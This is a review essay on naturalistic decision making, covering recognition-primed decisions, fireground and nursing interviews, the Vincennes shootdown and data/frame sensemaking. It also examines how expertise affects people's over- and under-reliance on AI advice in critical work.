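# Naturalistic decision making and how expertise shapes the use of AI advice in critical work

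## What naturalistic decision making studies and how reliance on advice is measured

Naturalistic decision making (NDM), which took shape in the 1980s, is the study of how experienced people make decisions in real work, under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. Many of these people now work with machines that give advice. Suppose a nurse with fifteen years on a hospital ward thinks a patient is getting worse. The patient looks greyer and answers more slowly than an hour ago. But the ward's warning system, which computes a risk score from pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, rates the risk as low. The nurse can call the doctor anyway, or wait because the score is low.

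There is some reason to side with the nurse. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), the book that introduced the field, cites a study of intensive care for premature babies in which experienced nurses recognised life-threatening infections 24 to 48 hours before laboratory tests could confirm them. To settle this case, we would also need to know how often such nurses suspect an infection that is not there, and how often the score is right when it differs from their judgement. Testing whether expertise helps people tell good machine advice from bad means looking at both the good advice that experts accept and the bad advice that they reject.

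### The conditions that the field studies

The opening chapter of Klein and colleagues' book, by Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly, lists eight conditions that characterize decisions in natural settings. A fire shows how these conditions combine. A commander looks through a basement window, sees a laundry chute on fire and sends a crew into the lower floors to put it out from above. Smoke then pours from the eaves because the fire has spread up the chute to the fourth floor. The commander calls a second unit, stops fighting the fire and orders a room-by-room search, and everyone gets out, although the building burns.

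The problem was not clearly defined when the crew arrived. Information was partial and went out of date within minutes, and the commander learned something from each action that shaped the next. The goal changed from saving a building to saving lives. Time was short, the stakes were high, several people had to act together, and the fire service had its own rules and priorities. Orasanu and Connolly did not expect any one job to show all eight of these conditions at their worst.

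Earlier research had mostly looked at one person choosing once from a fixed list of options. Klein (2008), a psychologist who helped to found naturalistic decision making (NDM), writes that those experiments had made it fairly clear by 1989 that people do not decide by laying out the options and scoring each on the same scales. NDM researchers went into the field to find out what people do instead. Their best-known answer is the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, in which experts recognise a situation as typical, think of one workable action and check it by imagining how it would go. Their main tool is cognitive task analysis, a set of structured interview and observation methods that draw out the cues and knowledge behind skilled judgement. Gore, Shortland and colleagues (2023), in *Naturalistic decision making (NDM)*, count the military, health and emergency services, intelligence,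 weather forecasting and trading among the usual settings for this research.

Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, explains that NDM concentrates on tasks with no right answer and so takes the experts' own strategies as the standard. That is reasonable for describing skill and teaching it to others, but it cannot show whether an expert or a machine's advice was right. To judge between a nurse and a warning system, for example, someone has to establish what was wrong with the patient.

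### The Vincennes, TADMUS and the 1989 meeting

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and 290 people died, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. About seven minutes passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire.

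The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's captain was told the airliner was descending, although the ship's computers recorded it climbing the whole time. The false reports came from a crew member whose own display would have shown a steady climb. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed them on without checking the readout in front of him, and the large screens the captain used could not show altitude in real time. The crew also labeled the airliner an F-14 because an operator had picked up a military identification code and attached it to the airliner, though the signal may well have come from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. Accepting the misleading code and overlooking the correct altitude both fitted the story that a fighter was attacking. The investigators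 used a term from the Navy's medical experts, "scenario fulfillment", to describe how a person who is sure of a story unconsciously distorts the data to fit it.

The U.S. Department of Defense's own file contains conflicting views on how much the altitude error mattered. The general who first reviewed the findings thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that this report alone was unlikely to have been decisive, because little time was left and much else was uncertain. The investigation recommended a study of stress on the crews of such ships.

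The Navy then set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces it to two incidents with opposite errors. The captain of the USS Stark held fire against an incoming aircraft and lost members of the crew, while the captain of the Vincennes fired on an aircraft that was harmless. The programme's designers drew on NDM theory and built displays to match the way experienced officers already thought, which was to compare a situation with remembered ones and to build a story that explains the evidence. They had reason to try something new, because baseline tests reported in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) found that the existing arrangements did not serve experienced decision makers well.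 *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes how the researchers tested training and decision aids separately for seven years and together for the last two. In that last phase, six-member teams played the roles of a ship's air defence crew in simulated Persian Gulf scenarios.

The founding of NDM seems less closely tied to the Vincennes disaster than *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) implies. The paper says that the disaster led to TADMUS, and "thus it was" that some 30 researchers met in 1989. But the US Army's research institute had started its own programme on decision making in 1985, three years before the disaster, and it sponsored the meeting, held in Dayton, Ohio, from 25 to 27 September. Klein's 1997 account names the Army as sole sponsor. The disaster brought the Navy in and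 gave the subject urgency.

### Who counts as an expert

Domain expertise means skill in the work itself, such as nursing or firefighting. Studies measure it in several ways, and the choice of measure can change a study's result.

Years of service and rank are the easiest measures of expertise to record. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, includes 34 studies that looked at expertise, most of which separated experts from others by years of experience or level of training. Both measures can mislead. A nurse with twenty years in adult surgery who moved to newborn care last month is senior by either measure, but may miss what a junior colleague on that ward would notice.

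NDM researchers more often identify experts by asking their colleagues. If firefighters agree that a fire would not have spread so far with a certain captain in charge, that captain counts as an expert. Kahneman and Klein think this method is good enough for most NDM studies, provided that the consensus reflects real success. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, see a danger in it, because an astrologer may reason consistently, even eloquently, in a way that has no link to performance. Adding self-ratings doesn't help much. In workshops reported in *Expert Status and Performance*, they correlated with peer ratings at 0.85, which suggests that the two carry much the same information about reputation but does not show that either tracks accuracy.

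The remaining option is to test people. One prominent approach, summarised by Lee et al. (2012), requires experts to tell different cases apart and to do so consistently. Researchers have applied it to livestock judges, auditors and medical staff. It works even where nobody knows the right answer, but for the same reason, someone whose judgements are consistent but wrong might pass. Where the right answer eventually becomes known, scoring judgements against it is the better test, though it takes considerable resources.

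Who counts as an expert can depend on how researchers measure expertise. In a small study from October 2026, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched 20 professionals do a data-science task with an AI agent. Five were data scientists by job title. When the researchers scored people's own reports of their data-science skills and experience, eight counted as experts: the five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer. An analysis by job title would have classed the product managers and the software engineer as novices. Both product managers scored above four of the five data scientists.

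Knowledge of AI is different from domain expertise. A nurse may read patients very well but not know that the risk score leaves out skin colour and slow answers, while a colleague may know exactly what goes into the score but judge patients poorly. Either kind of knowledge could help someone spot bad advice, so a study that combines them cannot show which one helped. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on used-car listings, measured them separately, with one question on familiarity with car prices and three on familiarity with AI. Ma and colleagues separated them less clearly, because their score for domain expertise includes how often people do data-science work with AI help. In their sample, expertise and trust in AI had a correlation of 0.51, some of which may come from this overlap.

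### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is a person's attitude towards an adviser or system, while reliance is whether the person follows the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and stress this distinction because people can distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it only because it agrees with them. Data from Ma and colleagues support the distinction. People who trusted the AI more at the start were more confident in the finished work (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not find that work more complete or more valid. People's stated willingness to delegate also predicted only weakly how much they delegated. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for recording what people do.

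Such a record becomes informative once somebody has established the right answers. AI advice, meaning any prediction, alert, diagnosis or recommended action from a machine that a person may accept or reject, is right or wrong, and the person follows it or does not. Following wrong advice is over-reliance. Rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Suppose that a person judges 100 cases with two possible answers each, and that the AI is right in 80 of them:

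| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (80 cases) | 70: right answer | 10: wrong answer (under-reliance) |
| AI is wrong (20 cases) | 12: wrong answer (over-reliance) | 8: right answer |

Under-reliance is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. Over-reliance is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The person ends with 70 + 8 = 78 right answers, two fewer than the AI alone.

This person can tell good advice from bad to some degree, following 87.5% of the right advice and only 60% of the wrong. Someone who also followed 82 recommendations, but picked them at random, would get about 69 answers right, nine fewer than this person. The AI alone still does better, because this person gained eight right answers by rejecting wrong advice but lost ten by rejecting right advice.

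In general, if the AI is right in a share $p$ of cases, and $u$ and $o$ are the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, the person's final accuracy is

$$p(1-u) + (1-p)(1-o).$$

The person beats the AI only when $(1-p)(1-o)$ is larger than $pu$. If the AI were right in 95 cases out of 100 and the two rates stayed the same, the person would get about 85 right, ten fewer than the AI. The more accurate the AI is, the more unnecessary overrides reduce the person's accuracy on average, and an expert whose habits suited an older system can do worse with a new one.

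The example differs from some workplaces in two ways. First, it has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects the wrong one gets the right one. This is why the measure of appropriate reliance in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* equals final accuracy. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis, however, may then make a different wrong one. Second, the sum counts all errors equally, but on a ward a missed deterioration can kill a patient, while a needless call takes a few minutes of a doctor's time. A nurse who overrides many low scores may therefore be acting sensibly even if total accuracy falls.

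People can also agree with the AI without being influenced by its advice. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a procedure in which people answer first, see the advice and then may change their minds. Suppose the person in the example was right at first in 60 of the 80 cases where the AI was right, and in 12 of the other 20. That makes 72 right answers without the advice, so the advice helped. But the person switched in only ten of the 20 cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right. That 50% rate is a better measure of openness to correction than the 87.5%. The procedure can miss some of the advice's influence in practice, because a score already on the screen when the nurse reaches the bed may shape the first judgement too.

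Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of seeking and weighing information oneself. It is one possible cause of over-reliance, so the two terms should not be used interchangeably. A nurse who examines the patient carefully and wrongly agrees with the low score has over-relied without automation bias. A nurse who never looks at the patient shows the bias even when the score is right, although those cases would count as successes in the table.

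### Why different kinds of evidence may disagree

Two recent papers cite findings that seem to conflict. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experienced radiologists who dismiss AI advice are more likely to reach a wrong diagnosis. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (2026) cites a study of 223 health professionals in which those with longer experience were less susceptible to wrong AI advice. Both findings can be true, because someone who rejects half of all advice, good and bad, has an over-reliance rate of 50%, which is better than the 60% in the example, but gets only 50 of 100 answers right. An experiment that tested only responses to wrong advice would record this as an improvement. This is a real risk, since 13 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis measured over-reliance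 and only eight measured under-reliance.

The choice of participants matters as much. Twenty of those 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, and *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) repeats an earlier survey's complaint that experts rarely take part even when the task calls for expertise. The setting can also change behaviour. Klein and colleagues' book cites research in which judges and parole officers recommended different sentences in a laboratory simulation than in court, apparently because the simulation left out things that mattered in court.

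Interviews with practitioners can reveal the cues they use and their reasons for doubting a system, but they depend on memory and seldom yield error rates. Theories explain how a person might come to see a case differently from a machine, but those explanations need to be tested separately. In experiments, researchers can fix the right answer in advance and count all four outcomes, though the task is usually simpler and the stakes lower. Records of systems in daily use show what staff did with real advice, but it can be hard to tell from them whether the advice was right. For example, if a nurse calls the doctor despite a low risk score and treatment works, the patient never deteriorates and the score looks correct. Studies over months or years test whether people who regularly use a machine keep the skill that lets them catch its errors, and trials of training and design test whether anything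 can improve the balance between the two kinds of error.

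## Interview evidence on how experienced practitioners decide under time pressure

The recognition-primed decision (RPD) model began with interviews with fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) examined how these commanders decide when a minute's delay can kill people. The US Army funded the work because it hoped to build automated decision aids based on what experts know.

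The researchers expected commanders who were short of time to compare only two options rather than many. They thought this idea was radical, but it turned out to be too cautious. According to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, a post by the company ShadowBox Training, the first fire chief Klein interviewed began by saying, "This is going to be a short interview. I don't make decisions."

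### The fireground interviews

The 26 officers worked for seven fire departments and had an average of 23 years of experience, with each having at least 12. They described 32 incidents that had challenged them as commanders: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. In an interview of about two hours, the officer first told the whole story without interruption, and the interviewers then went back through it to build a timeline. At each point where the officer might have acted differently, the interviewers asked about the goal, the available information, the other options, the reason for the choice and the mistakes a less experienced person might have made.

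Klein and colleagues then divided each incident into decision points, moments when the commander could have taken at least two courses of action. Commanders often saw no choice at these moments. When they could not name an alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might be foolish enough to try, and sometimes suggested options themselves. A decision point is therefore a choice that the researchers could identify, whether or not the commander had noticed it. The researchers call this part of their analysis "largely inferential".

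The researchers found 156 decision points. At 127 of them (81%), the commander recognised a typical situation and knew the typical response. These appear to include three cases in which a specific memory helped. In one, a chief saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another billboard falling, and had the crowd moved back. At 18 points (just under 12%), the commander compared options side by side, usually on a single consideration such as safety or time. At the remaining 11, the commander had to devise something new.

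One fire was very different from the rest. An oil tank ruptured and caught fire at a pumping station in midwinter, and crews from six small towns faced flames more than 50 feet high. They had never seen anything like it. They made little progress for two days and spent the third planning. The fire was contained after a week, largely because consultants who knew such fires saw at once what to do.

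| How the commander reached the decision | Pumping station (22 decisions) | All other incidents (134 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a typical situation and response | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 |

Comparing options was much more common at the pumping station, as we would expect if people fall back on it when they don't recognise the situation. But the chiefs there also had hours instead of seconds and decided in groups, and either difference could have led to more comparison.

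The overall percentages depend on how the researchers defined a decision point. They included points at which only a novice would have hesitated, which raises the share of decisions made without comparison, so a stricter definition would probably have given a figure below 81%. The timings are also rough. The researchers estimated that 132 of the 156 decisions took under a minute, but they counted a decision as that fast whenever an officer answered "immediately". They also acknowledge that the estimates leave out the time spent sizing up the fire, which was often the most important part of the decision.

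### A rescue on an overpass

One incident from the report's appendix illustrates deciding without comparing options. On a winter night, a rescue squad found a woman who had fallen from an overpass and was lying semi-conscious across the metal bars that held a sign above a highway. Two of the crew climbed out without safety ropes and took hold of her just before she started to slide. The lieutenant in charge sent a ladder truck to the road below, to block the traffic and raise its ladder, and then had to find a way to secure her.

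The standard tool was a harness that snaps on from the front, but the woman was lying face down. The lieutenant imagined moving her into position and saw that this would endanger her and the crew. Attaching the harness from behind seemed likely to strain her back, and tests the next day confirmed that it would have. The lieutenant then thought of a rescue strap, which had the same drawback, and of other ways to loop the strap, which were too complicated to explain to the crew. The fourth idea was a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It could go on from behind, it had only one buckle, and the crew could tie a rope to it, so the lieutenant ordered it brought out. All this took less than a minute, and the lieutenant never compared one option with another.

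The belt failed because ladder belts are made to fit over thick protective coats, and the woman slipped through it when she slid off the bar. The crew on the ladder below caught her. The lieutenant realised only afterwards that a rope tied around her wrists would have worked. Firefighters no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool, so it had not come to mind.

The lieutenant had spotted three bad ideas in under a minute by imagining how he would carry out each one, but he missed that the fourth was also bad. The researchers judged that the rope was the only workable choice, and his experience never brought it to mind. The decision would count as a success if judged only by its outcome.

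### The recognition-primed decision model

The RPD model explains how people can often act well without comparing options. An experienced person who recognises a situation as typical knows which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what action usually works. They then imagine carrying out that action, a step called mental simulation, and go ahead if they foresee no problem. If they foresee a flaw, they try to fix it, and they consider the next most typical action only if they can't. They stop searching at the first action that is good enough, which Herbert Simon called "satisficing" in the 1950s.

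Klein distinguishes three variants of the process. In a simple match, both the situation and the action are obvious. At one ordinary house fire, the commander sent a hose in to hit the seat of the fire. The interviewers asked about going round the back, which might have been faster. The commander had never considered it, but could explain that it was wrong because water from behind drives the fire further into the house. Even a decision that felt automatic drew on knowledge that a novice might lack.

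In the second variant, the situation is unclear and the person has to diagnose it, often by building a story that explains the evidence (later theory calls such a story a frame). At a plastics factory, a commander aimed hoses at the source of the smoke and waited for it to turn white, which should happen within 30 to 60 seconds if the water is reaching the fire. When it did not, the commander concluded that the fire was burning further inside. In the third variant, the situation is clear but the person has to check the action, as on the overpass.

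Klein reports that in studies of tank platoon leaders, design engineers, firefighters and military planners, the model accounted for between 50% and 95% of experienced people's decisions. He suggests that people rely on recognition when they are experienced, time is short, conditions keep changing and goals are vague. They compare options when they must justify a choice, settle a disagreement, find the best answer or do a lot of calculation.

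### Interviews with nurses and doctors

The fireground interview grew into a standard technique called the critical decision method. A practitioner recalls a difficult incident, and the interviewer builds a timeline and asks what cues the practitioner noticed at each turning point, what they inferred and what options they saw. Both psychologists and designers use the method. *Decision-centered design of a clinical decision support system for acute management* used it to compare emergency physicians with specialists in congenital heart disease and find out what the emergency physicians were missing.

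The method suits skills that people find hard to put into words, such as those of the nurses who noticed infections in premature babies before laboratory tests showed them. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) used it to find out what such nurses look for when assessing babies for necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel infection that kills 20% to 40% of the babies who develop it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Militello interviewed 14 nurses whose managers had named them as experts and five with one to three years of experience in newborn intensive care.

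Nearly every early sign had an innocent explanation on its own, so the nurses watched for combinations. One or two early signs in the gut, such as a slightly larger belly, made them suspicious. If they also saw signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. A hard or discoloured abdomen meant that the baby needed attention at once. The interviews recovered useful knowledge that nursing textbooks lacked. The textbooks often listed the signs without separating early from late ones and included little about signs elsewhere in the body.

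The interviews did not show how often the nurses were right. Militello asked about false alarms and missed cases as well as correct hunches, but did not report how common each was and left laboratory results out of the analysis.

Militello was also surprised to find few differences between the two groups, and suggested that two years of nursing may be enough to learn these strategies. If so, a study comparing staff with five and fifteen years' experience could find no difference even where expertise matters a great deal.

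More recently, *Diagnostic Expertise in the Emergency Department* (2025) drew on interviews with 43 practitioners with experience in three departments. The team's summary, ShadowBox Training's *Guarding Against Fixation, Leaning on Stories* (2026), reports that practitioners described using a story to connect the symptoms to a possible diagnosis in 63.3% of the cases analysed. In only 30% did they list the possible diagnoses and rule them in or out. Experienced practitioners worried about fixation, which means settling on one explanation too early, and often wanted to interpret the data without hearing anyone else's view. One did not want to be told that a heart tracing was normal before reading it. Because the team set out to study successful diagnoses and had no comparison with failures, we cannot tell whether such habits prevent errors.

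*Expert decision-making in clinicians* (Irvine, Van Der Meer and Megiddo, 2025) applied the fireground categories to 67 decisions that doctors at a UK hospital made by telephone about whether patients needed to come in. Consultants, the senior doctors, said that one solution would come to mind and that they would check it, considering no others if it worked. Trainees mostly described thinking of several solutions and choosing between them.

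This looks like the difference the RPD model would predict, although the coded decisions show less contrast. Both groups relied mainly on standard responses to familiar problems, and the clearest difference was that only consultants devised new solutions. The study included just three trainees. The lead author, herself a consultant, did all the observing and interviewing and contributed six of the decisions.

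### Memory, self-report and the quality of decisions

The fireground report's most dramatic example of violated expectations also illustrates the problems with memory. A captain was directing water at flames inside a house, but the room stayed unusually hot and was strangely quiet. The captain ordered the crew out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The fire had been in the basement. The captain credited a "sixth sense", while the researchers inferred that the mismatch between heat, sound and water had been the warning.

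The interview took place ten years after the fire, and the report gives two versions of what happened. In the main text, the crew left and the floor gave way within a minute. In the appendix, the captain stayed behind to look for a missing firefighter and jumped from a window as the floor fell. The difference may only reflect how the researchers condensed the story, but an account given ten years later cannot establish what the captain was thinking moment to moment.

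Most of the evidence relies on fairly recent memories. Nineteen of the 32 fireground incidents were less than a year old, and Klein and colleagues cite research in which people reported unusual events at work more accurately than routine ones. Irvine and colleagues questioned doctors immediately after each call. *An investigation of operational decision making in situ* (Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey, 2015) used first-person video from real incidents in the UK, which the researchers coded independently and also used to prompt commanders' memories. It found that decisions differed markedly from the models behind official guidance. This supports the claim that commanders do not follow those models, but it does not show that they follow the RPD model, which is only one of many alternatives.

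Self-reports could be wrong even if people remembered perfectly, because they may not know how they reached a decision. Manojlovich, Cassady and colleagues (2025) note in *Using Video Ethnography and Stimulated Recall Interviews to Describe the Diagnostic Process* that diagnosis is partly unconscious and hard for physicians to describe. A fire officer who remembers only one option may have rejected another too quickly to notice.

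Klein and colleagues asked officers what they had seen, heard and thought at a given moment, rather than simply asking why they had acted. They also looked first for signs of calculation and comparison, and turned to other explanations only when they found none. The officers' answers contradicted the researchers' expectations, so it seems unlikely that the officers were just trying to please them. But this does not show that the officers could observe their own thinking, and the researchers offer the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

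The coding adds some uncertainty. Each fireground incident took three to seven hours to code, and the researchers did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. Militello did test this and found high agreement on which cues the nurses had noticed (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only moderate agreement on what they had done (0.50).

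Another objection is that officers chose memorable incidents. Klein and colleagues reply that difficult cases should have produced more comparison than usual, so this choice worked against their conclusion. They add that many decisions within those incidents were routine. I think this reply is convincing about how commanders decide, but it has no bearing on whether their decisions are good.

Klein and colleagues write that their interviews examined how people made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct. In *Gary Klein's Sources of Power*, a review of Klein's later book, Collins (2019) finds little evidence in the book that experience becomes expertise, beyond the observation that novices are lost in many of the jobs studied. Collins suggests that a simple algorithm or a person with basic training might be a better benchmark than a novice. The algorithm is the more useful comparison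 when deciding whether an expert should overrule a machine.

Klein also studied failures. Collins recounts that a review of 25 decisions with poor outcomes attributed 16 to lack of experience. The next most common cause was missing information, followed by people noticing a problem but explaining it away during mental simulation, the step that is supposed to catch bad ideas.

Chess allows a direct test of first ideas because grandmasters can judge the moves. In a 1995 experiment that Klein describes, 16 skilled players thought aloud about four positions while researchers noted the first move each mentioned. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%) playable, but 41 of the 64 first moves (64%) were among those 20. This is good evidence that experience can bring a workable option to mind first.

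The chess study doesn't show that a player's first option is the best they could find. More than a third of the first moves were not acceptable, which makes the checking step important, and random legal moves are an easy standard to beat. Chess players can also see the whole board, whereas firefighters may be unable to see a fire burning in the basement.

### What the model predicts about advice

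None of these studies tested advice from a machine, but Klein and colleagues drew a prediction about decision aids from the RPD model in 1988. They expected that under time pressure, people would either not use aids that offer options or perform worse with them, while aids that help people understand the situation would improve performance. This prediction and the ones below are hypotheses that need evidence from people receiving advice.

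If an expert recognises a situation and decides within seconds, a recommendation that arrives later should change little unless it disagrees with the decision and gives the expert a reason to reconsider. The fireground report has two examples involving human advisers. At a car crash with jammed doors, firefighters shouted for a hydraulic tool to prise the metal apart, which was standard procedure. The acting lieutenant had noticed that the roof was almost severed, imagined lifting the driver out through the top, and successfully did that instead. At the plastics factory, a captain on the roof reported that the fire was getting out of hand. He and the commander were not used to working together, and he had to climb down and repeat the warning face to face before the commander would reconsider. The model predicts some resistance to advice in both cases, although only the lieutenant was right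 to resist.

The same advice should have more influence if it arrives before the expert has recognized the situation, because it can shape what the expert sees. Practitioners seem aware of this. The consultants whom Irvine and colleagues observed worried that hearing a patient's background too early could bias them, much like the practitioner who wanted to read heart tracings fresh.

A ranked list of options is meant for comparing them, which experts under time pressure seldom do. We expect these experts to look for their own choice on the list, or to take the top item and check it by imagining it carried out. A list should suit people better when they have time, or when they must find the best option and defend it. It might also help by including an option the expert has not thought of. For example, if there had been time to read it, a list that included a rope could have helped the lieutenant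 on the overpass.

The model also suggests that experts catch wrong advice mainly by noticing that something does not fit their expectations. There is little direct evidence for this, since Klein and colleagues found only three decision points out of 156 at which a mismatch made the commander rethink. If this is right, wrong advice that fits what the expert expects will be hard to catch, as were the false reports of a descending aircraft on the Vincennes. Advice should be easier to check if it includes a prediction, such as smoke turning white within a minute, than if it gives only a risk score.

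Having a view of the situation that does not come from the system should also help. Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021), in *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, describe a helicopter commander who, three minutes from landing, saw a wall around the target house that was not in the images supplied before the flight. The commander could see the mistake by looking out of the aircraft, but someone working only from the images could not have.

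Novices have fewer expectations to check advice against, so they probably follow more of it, whether it is right or wrong. *Characterizing novice expert differences in macrocognition*, based on interviews with five interns and six senior physicians, offers some indirect support for this. The interns relied too heavily on objective data and tended to explain away whatever did not fit their first idea.

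But an expert can be a novice at one kind of case, as the fire chiefs were at the pumping station. Two of the consultants in the UK hospital were also in this position, and became slow and uneasy when they tried to judge by telephone whether a patient had COVID-19. If the model is right, long experience will offer little protection against wrong advice in unfamiliar cases, where experts may most want advice.

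## The data/frame theory of how people make sense of a situation

An expert who misreads a situation may choose an action that suits a different problem. The data/frame theory is about sensemaking, which means working out what is going on, often after a surprise. It explains how people form a view of a situation and how they change that view or fail to. The theory first appeared in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006), after a three-year project for the US Army. A 2007 book chapter by Klein and other colleagues gave a fuller account.

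A frame is the story, map or explanation a person uses to organise data and to decide what counts as data. The theory's main claim is that people fit data into a frame and also fit a frame around the data, so neither comes first. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* (2026), a blog summary of the 2007 chapter, repeats its example from a Marine Corps exercise. A young sergeant watching a stretch of desert saw one enemy tank take cover and reported it. A brigadier general saw the same tank but knew that tanks rarely operate alone, so he looked where a second was likely to be. He found it, then located a camouflaged company and its supply post. The sergeant could have seen all this too, but had no reason to look for it.

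According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the chapter, *Klein et al*, people build their first frame from at most three or four pieces of data, called anchors, and stop trying to make sense of a situation once the frame explains all the important data. If people do choose their data in this way, anyone who designs a system to filter data for an expert has already made part of the expert's judgement.

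### Six activities in one invented case

The Army project's final report, *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), divides sensemaking into six activities. They can come in any order, and people often need only a few of them. The following case is invented to include all six.

A man of 62 had a hip operation two days ago. A nurse finds him grimacing, with a pulse of 112, and sees that his last painkiller was seven hours ago. These three facts anchor the frame that he is in pain because the drug has worn off. The nurse asks where it hurts, checks which dose is due and gives it. The nurse is *elaborating* the frame by adding detail and looking for data to fill the gaps.

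Then the ward's AI system sends an alert that he is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The nurse reasons that surgery alone can raise the pulse, and that the system often sends alerts about surgical patients. The nurse is *preserving* the frame by playing down or explaining away data that do not fit it.

An hour later the pain has eased, but the pulse is 118 and the patient is sweating. If pain had caused the fast pulse, the pulse should have slowed by now. The nurse starts *questioning* the frame, as people do when an expectation fails or the data conflict. The nurse then starts *comparing* two frames, pain and infection, by looking for evidence that would tell them apart. The wound looks clean, the chest sounds clear and the patient's temperature has barely risen, so infection does not fit well either.

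The nurse now has no good explanation and is *seeking* a frame, which involves finding new anchors and piecing together whatever knowledge seems relevant. The patient is plucking at the sheets and thinks he is at home. His daughter says on the phone that he drinks most of a bottle of spirits a day, and he has gone three days without a drink. The nurse decides this is probably alcohol withdrawal. In *reframing*, people recover data they had discarded and give old data a new meaning. When the patient's hand shook at breakfast, the nurse put it down to weakness after surgery, but now counts it as evidence of withdrawal. The goal also changes, from relieving pain to getting a doctor to treat the withdrawal before the patient has a seizure.

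The alert was wrong about sepsis, but real changes in the patient's pulse and breathing had set it off. In the four-outcome classification of reliance, this counts as the nurse rejecting wrong advice. That classification doesn't capture that the alert was useful because it gave the nurse a reason to look at the patient again.

### The studies of information operations officers

The evidence for the theory comes largely from officers in information operations, whose job is to influence what local people and opponents believe. In the project's first year, six experts and six novices read scenarios based on real peacekeeping incidents in Bosnia. Each scenario had 11 to 17 short reports, which the officers read one at a time while saying what they thought was happening. In one scenario, a sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, which spread when people moved to a second camp.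 The researchers also added messages unrelated to the main events.

All 12 officers looked for connections between messages, even the irrelevant ones, and both groups inferred causes and effects in similar ways. But the experts found more connections and more opportunities to act, and were more likely to question the quality of the data. Novices tended to take reports at face value and sometimes dismissed important ones as noise. Sieck and colleagues concluded that there was little point in teaching novices to think like experts, because novices already used the same strategies and mainly lacked knowledge. The comparison is rough because the experts had so much to say that they finished only one scenario in the two hours, while the novices finished two.

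In the third year, the researchers reanalysed the comments of 11 officers, five of them experts. The experts tended to work out what was happening before proposing any action, while the novices went back and forth between the two. The researchers numbered each person's statements in order and compared the average position of statements about action with that of statements about understanding. The gap was 13.2 places for experts and 3.8 for novices. With so few people, a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the groups were the same (p = 0.10), but the report's summary presents it as an established finding. Experts and novices did not differ reliably in how many storylines they followed, or in how much of their thinking went into elaborating, questioning and comparing.

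Two further experiments used the same 60 people: 20 members of the public, 23 officers who had almost finished their training and 17 with field experience. Colleagues had named four of those 17 as experts, though several participants said that the field was too new to have any. Everyone read accounts of two real incidents with the endings removed.

The first was about an Afghan governor who supported the government but had met US adversaries and then left town for several weeks. Of the people with field experience, 77% questioned the evidence against him, compared with 65% of the trainees and 45% of the public. The experienced group also considered more explanations than the trainees (1.41 on average against 0.78), but not reliably more than the public (1.15). The governor was actually trying to build bridges between factions. Only two people in the experienced group (12%) considered an explanation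 of that kind.

The second incident took place in Kosovo, where US forces had been protecting buses that took Serb students to college. As the forces withdrew their armoured escorts in stages, daily passengers fell from 60–80 to ten. Two especially useful questions were why the students had stopped riding and whether someone else was making the decision. The published percentages imply that five of the 17 people with field experience asked each question, compared with three of the other 43. Two of the four experts asked each one.

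The answer was that the students' mothers would not let them go. Only three of the 60 participants suggested anything about the family, and those with field experience did no better than the rest. But the participants were working from a page of text, so they could not put their questions to anyone in Kosovo. The result is fair evidence that experience improves the questions people ask about an anomaly, even though only five of the 17 experienced participants asked why the students had stopped, and only five asked who was deciding. It remains unclear whether experience also leads people to the right answer.

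### Fixation

Fixation means keeping a frame despite evidence that should have led a person to give it up. People do this by explaining away each piece of contrary data with arguments that Sieck and colleagues call "knowledge shields". One mistake can then cause the next. For example, a lost driver who mistakes another church for the one on the map will probably misidentify the next landmark too.

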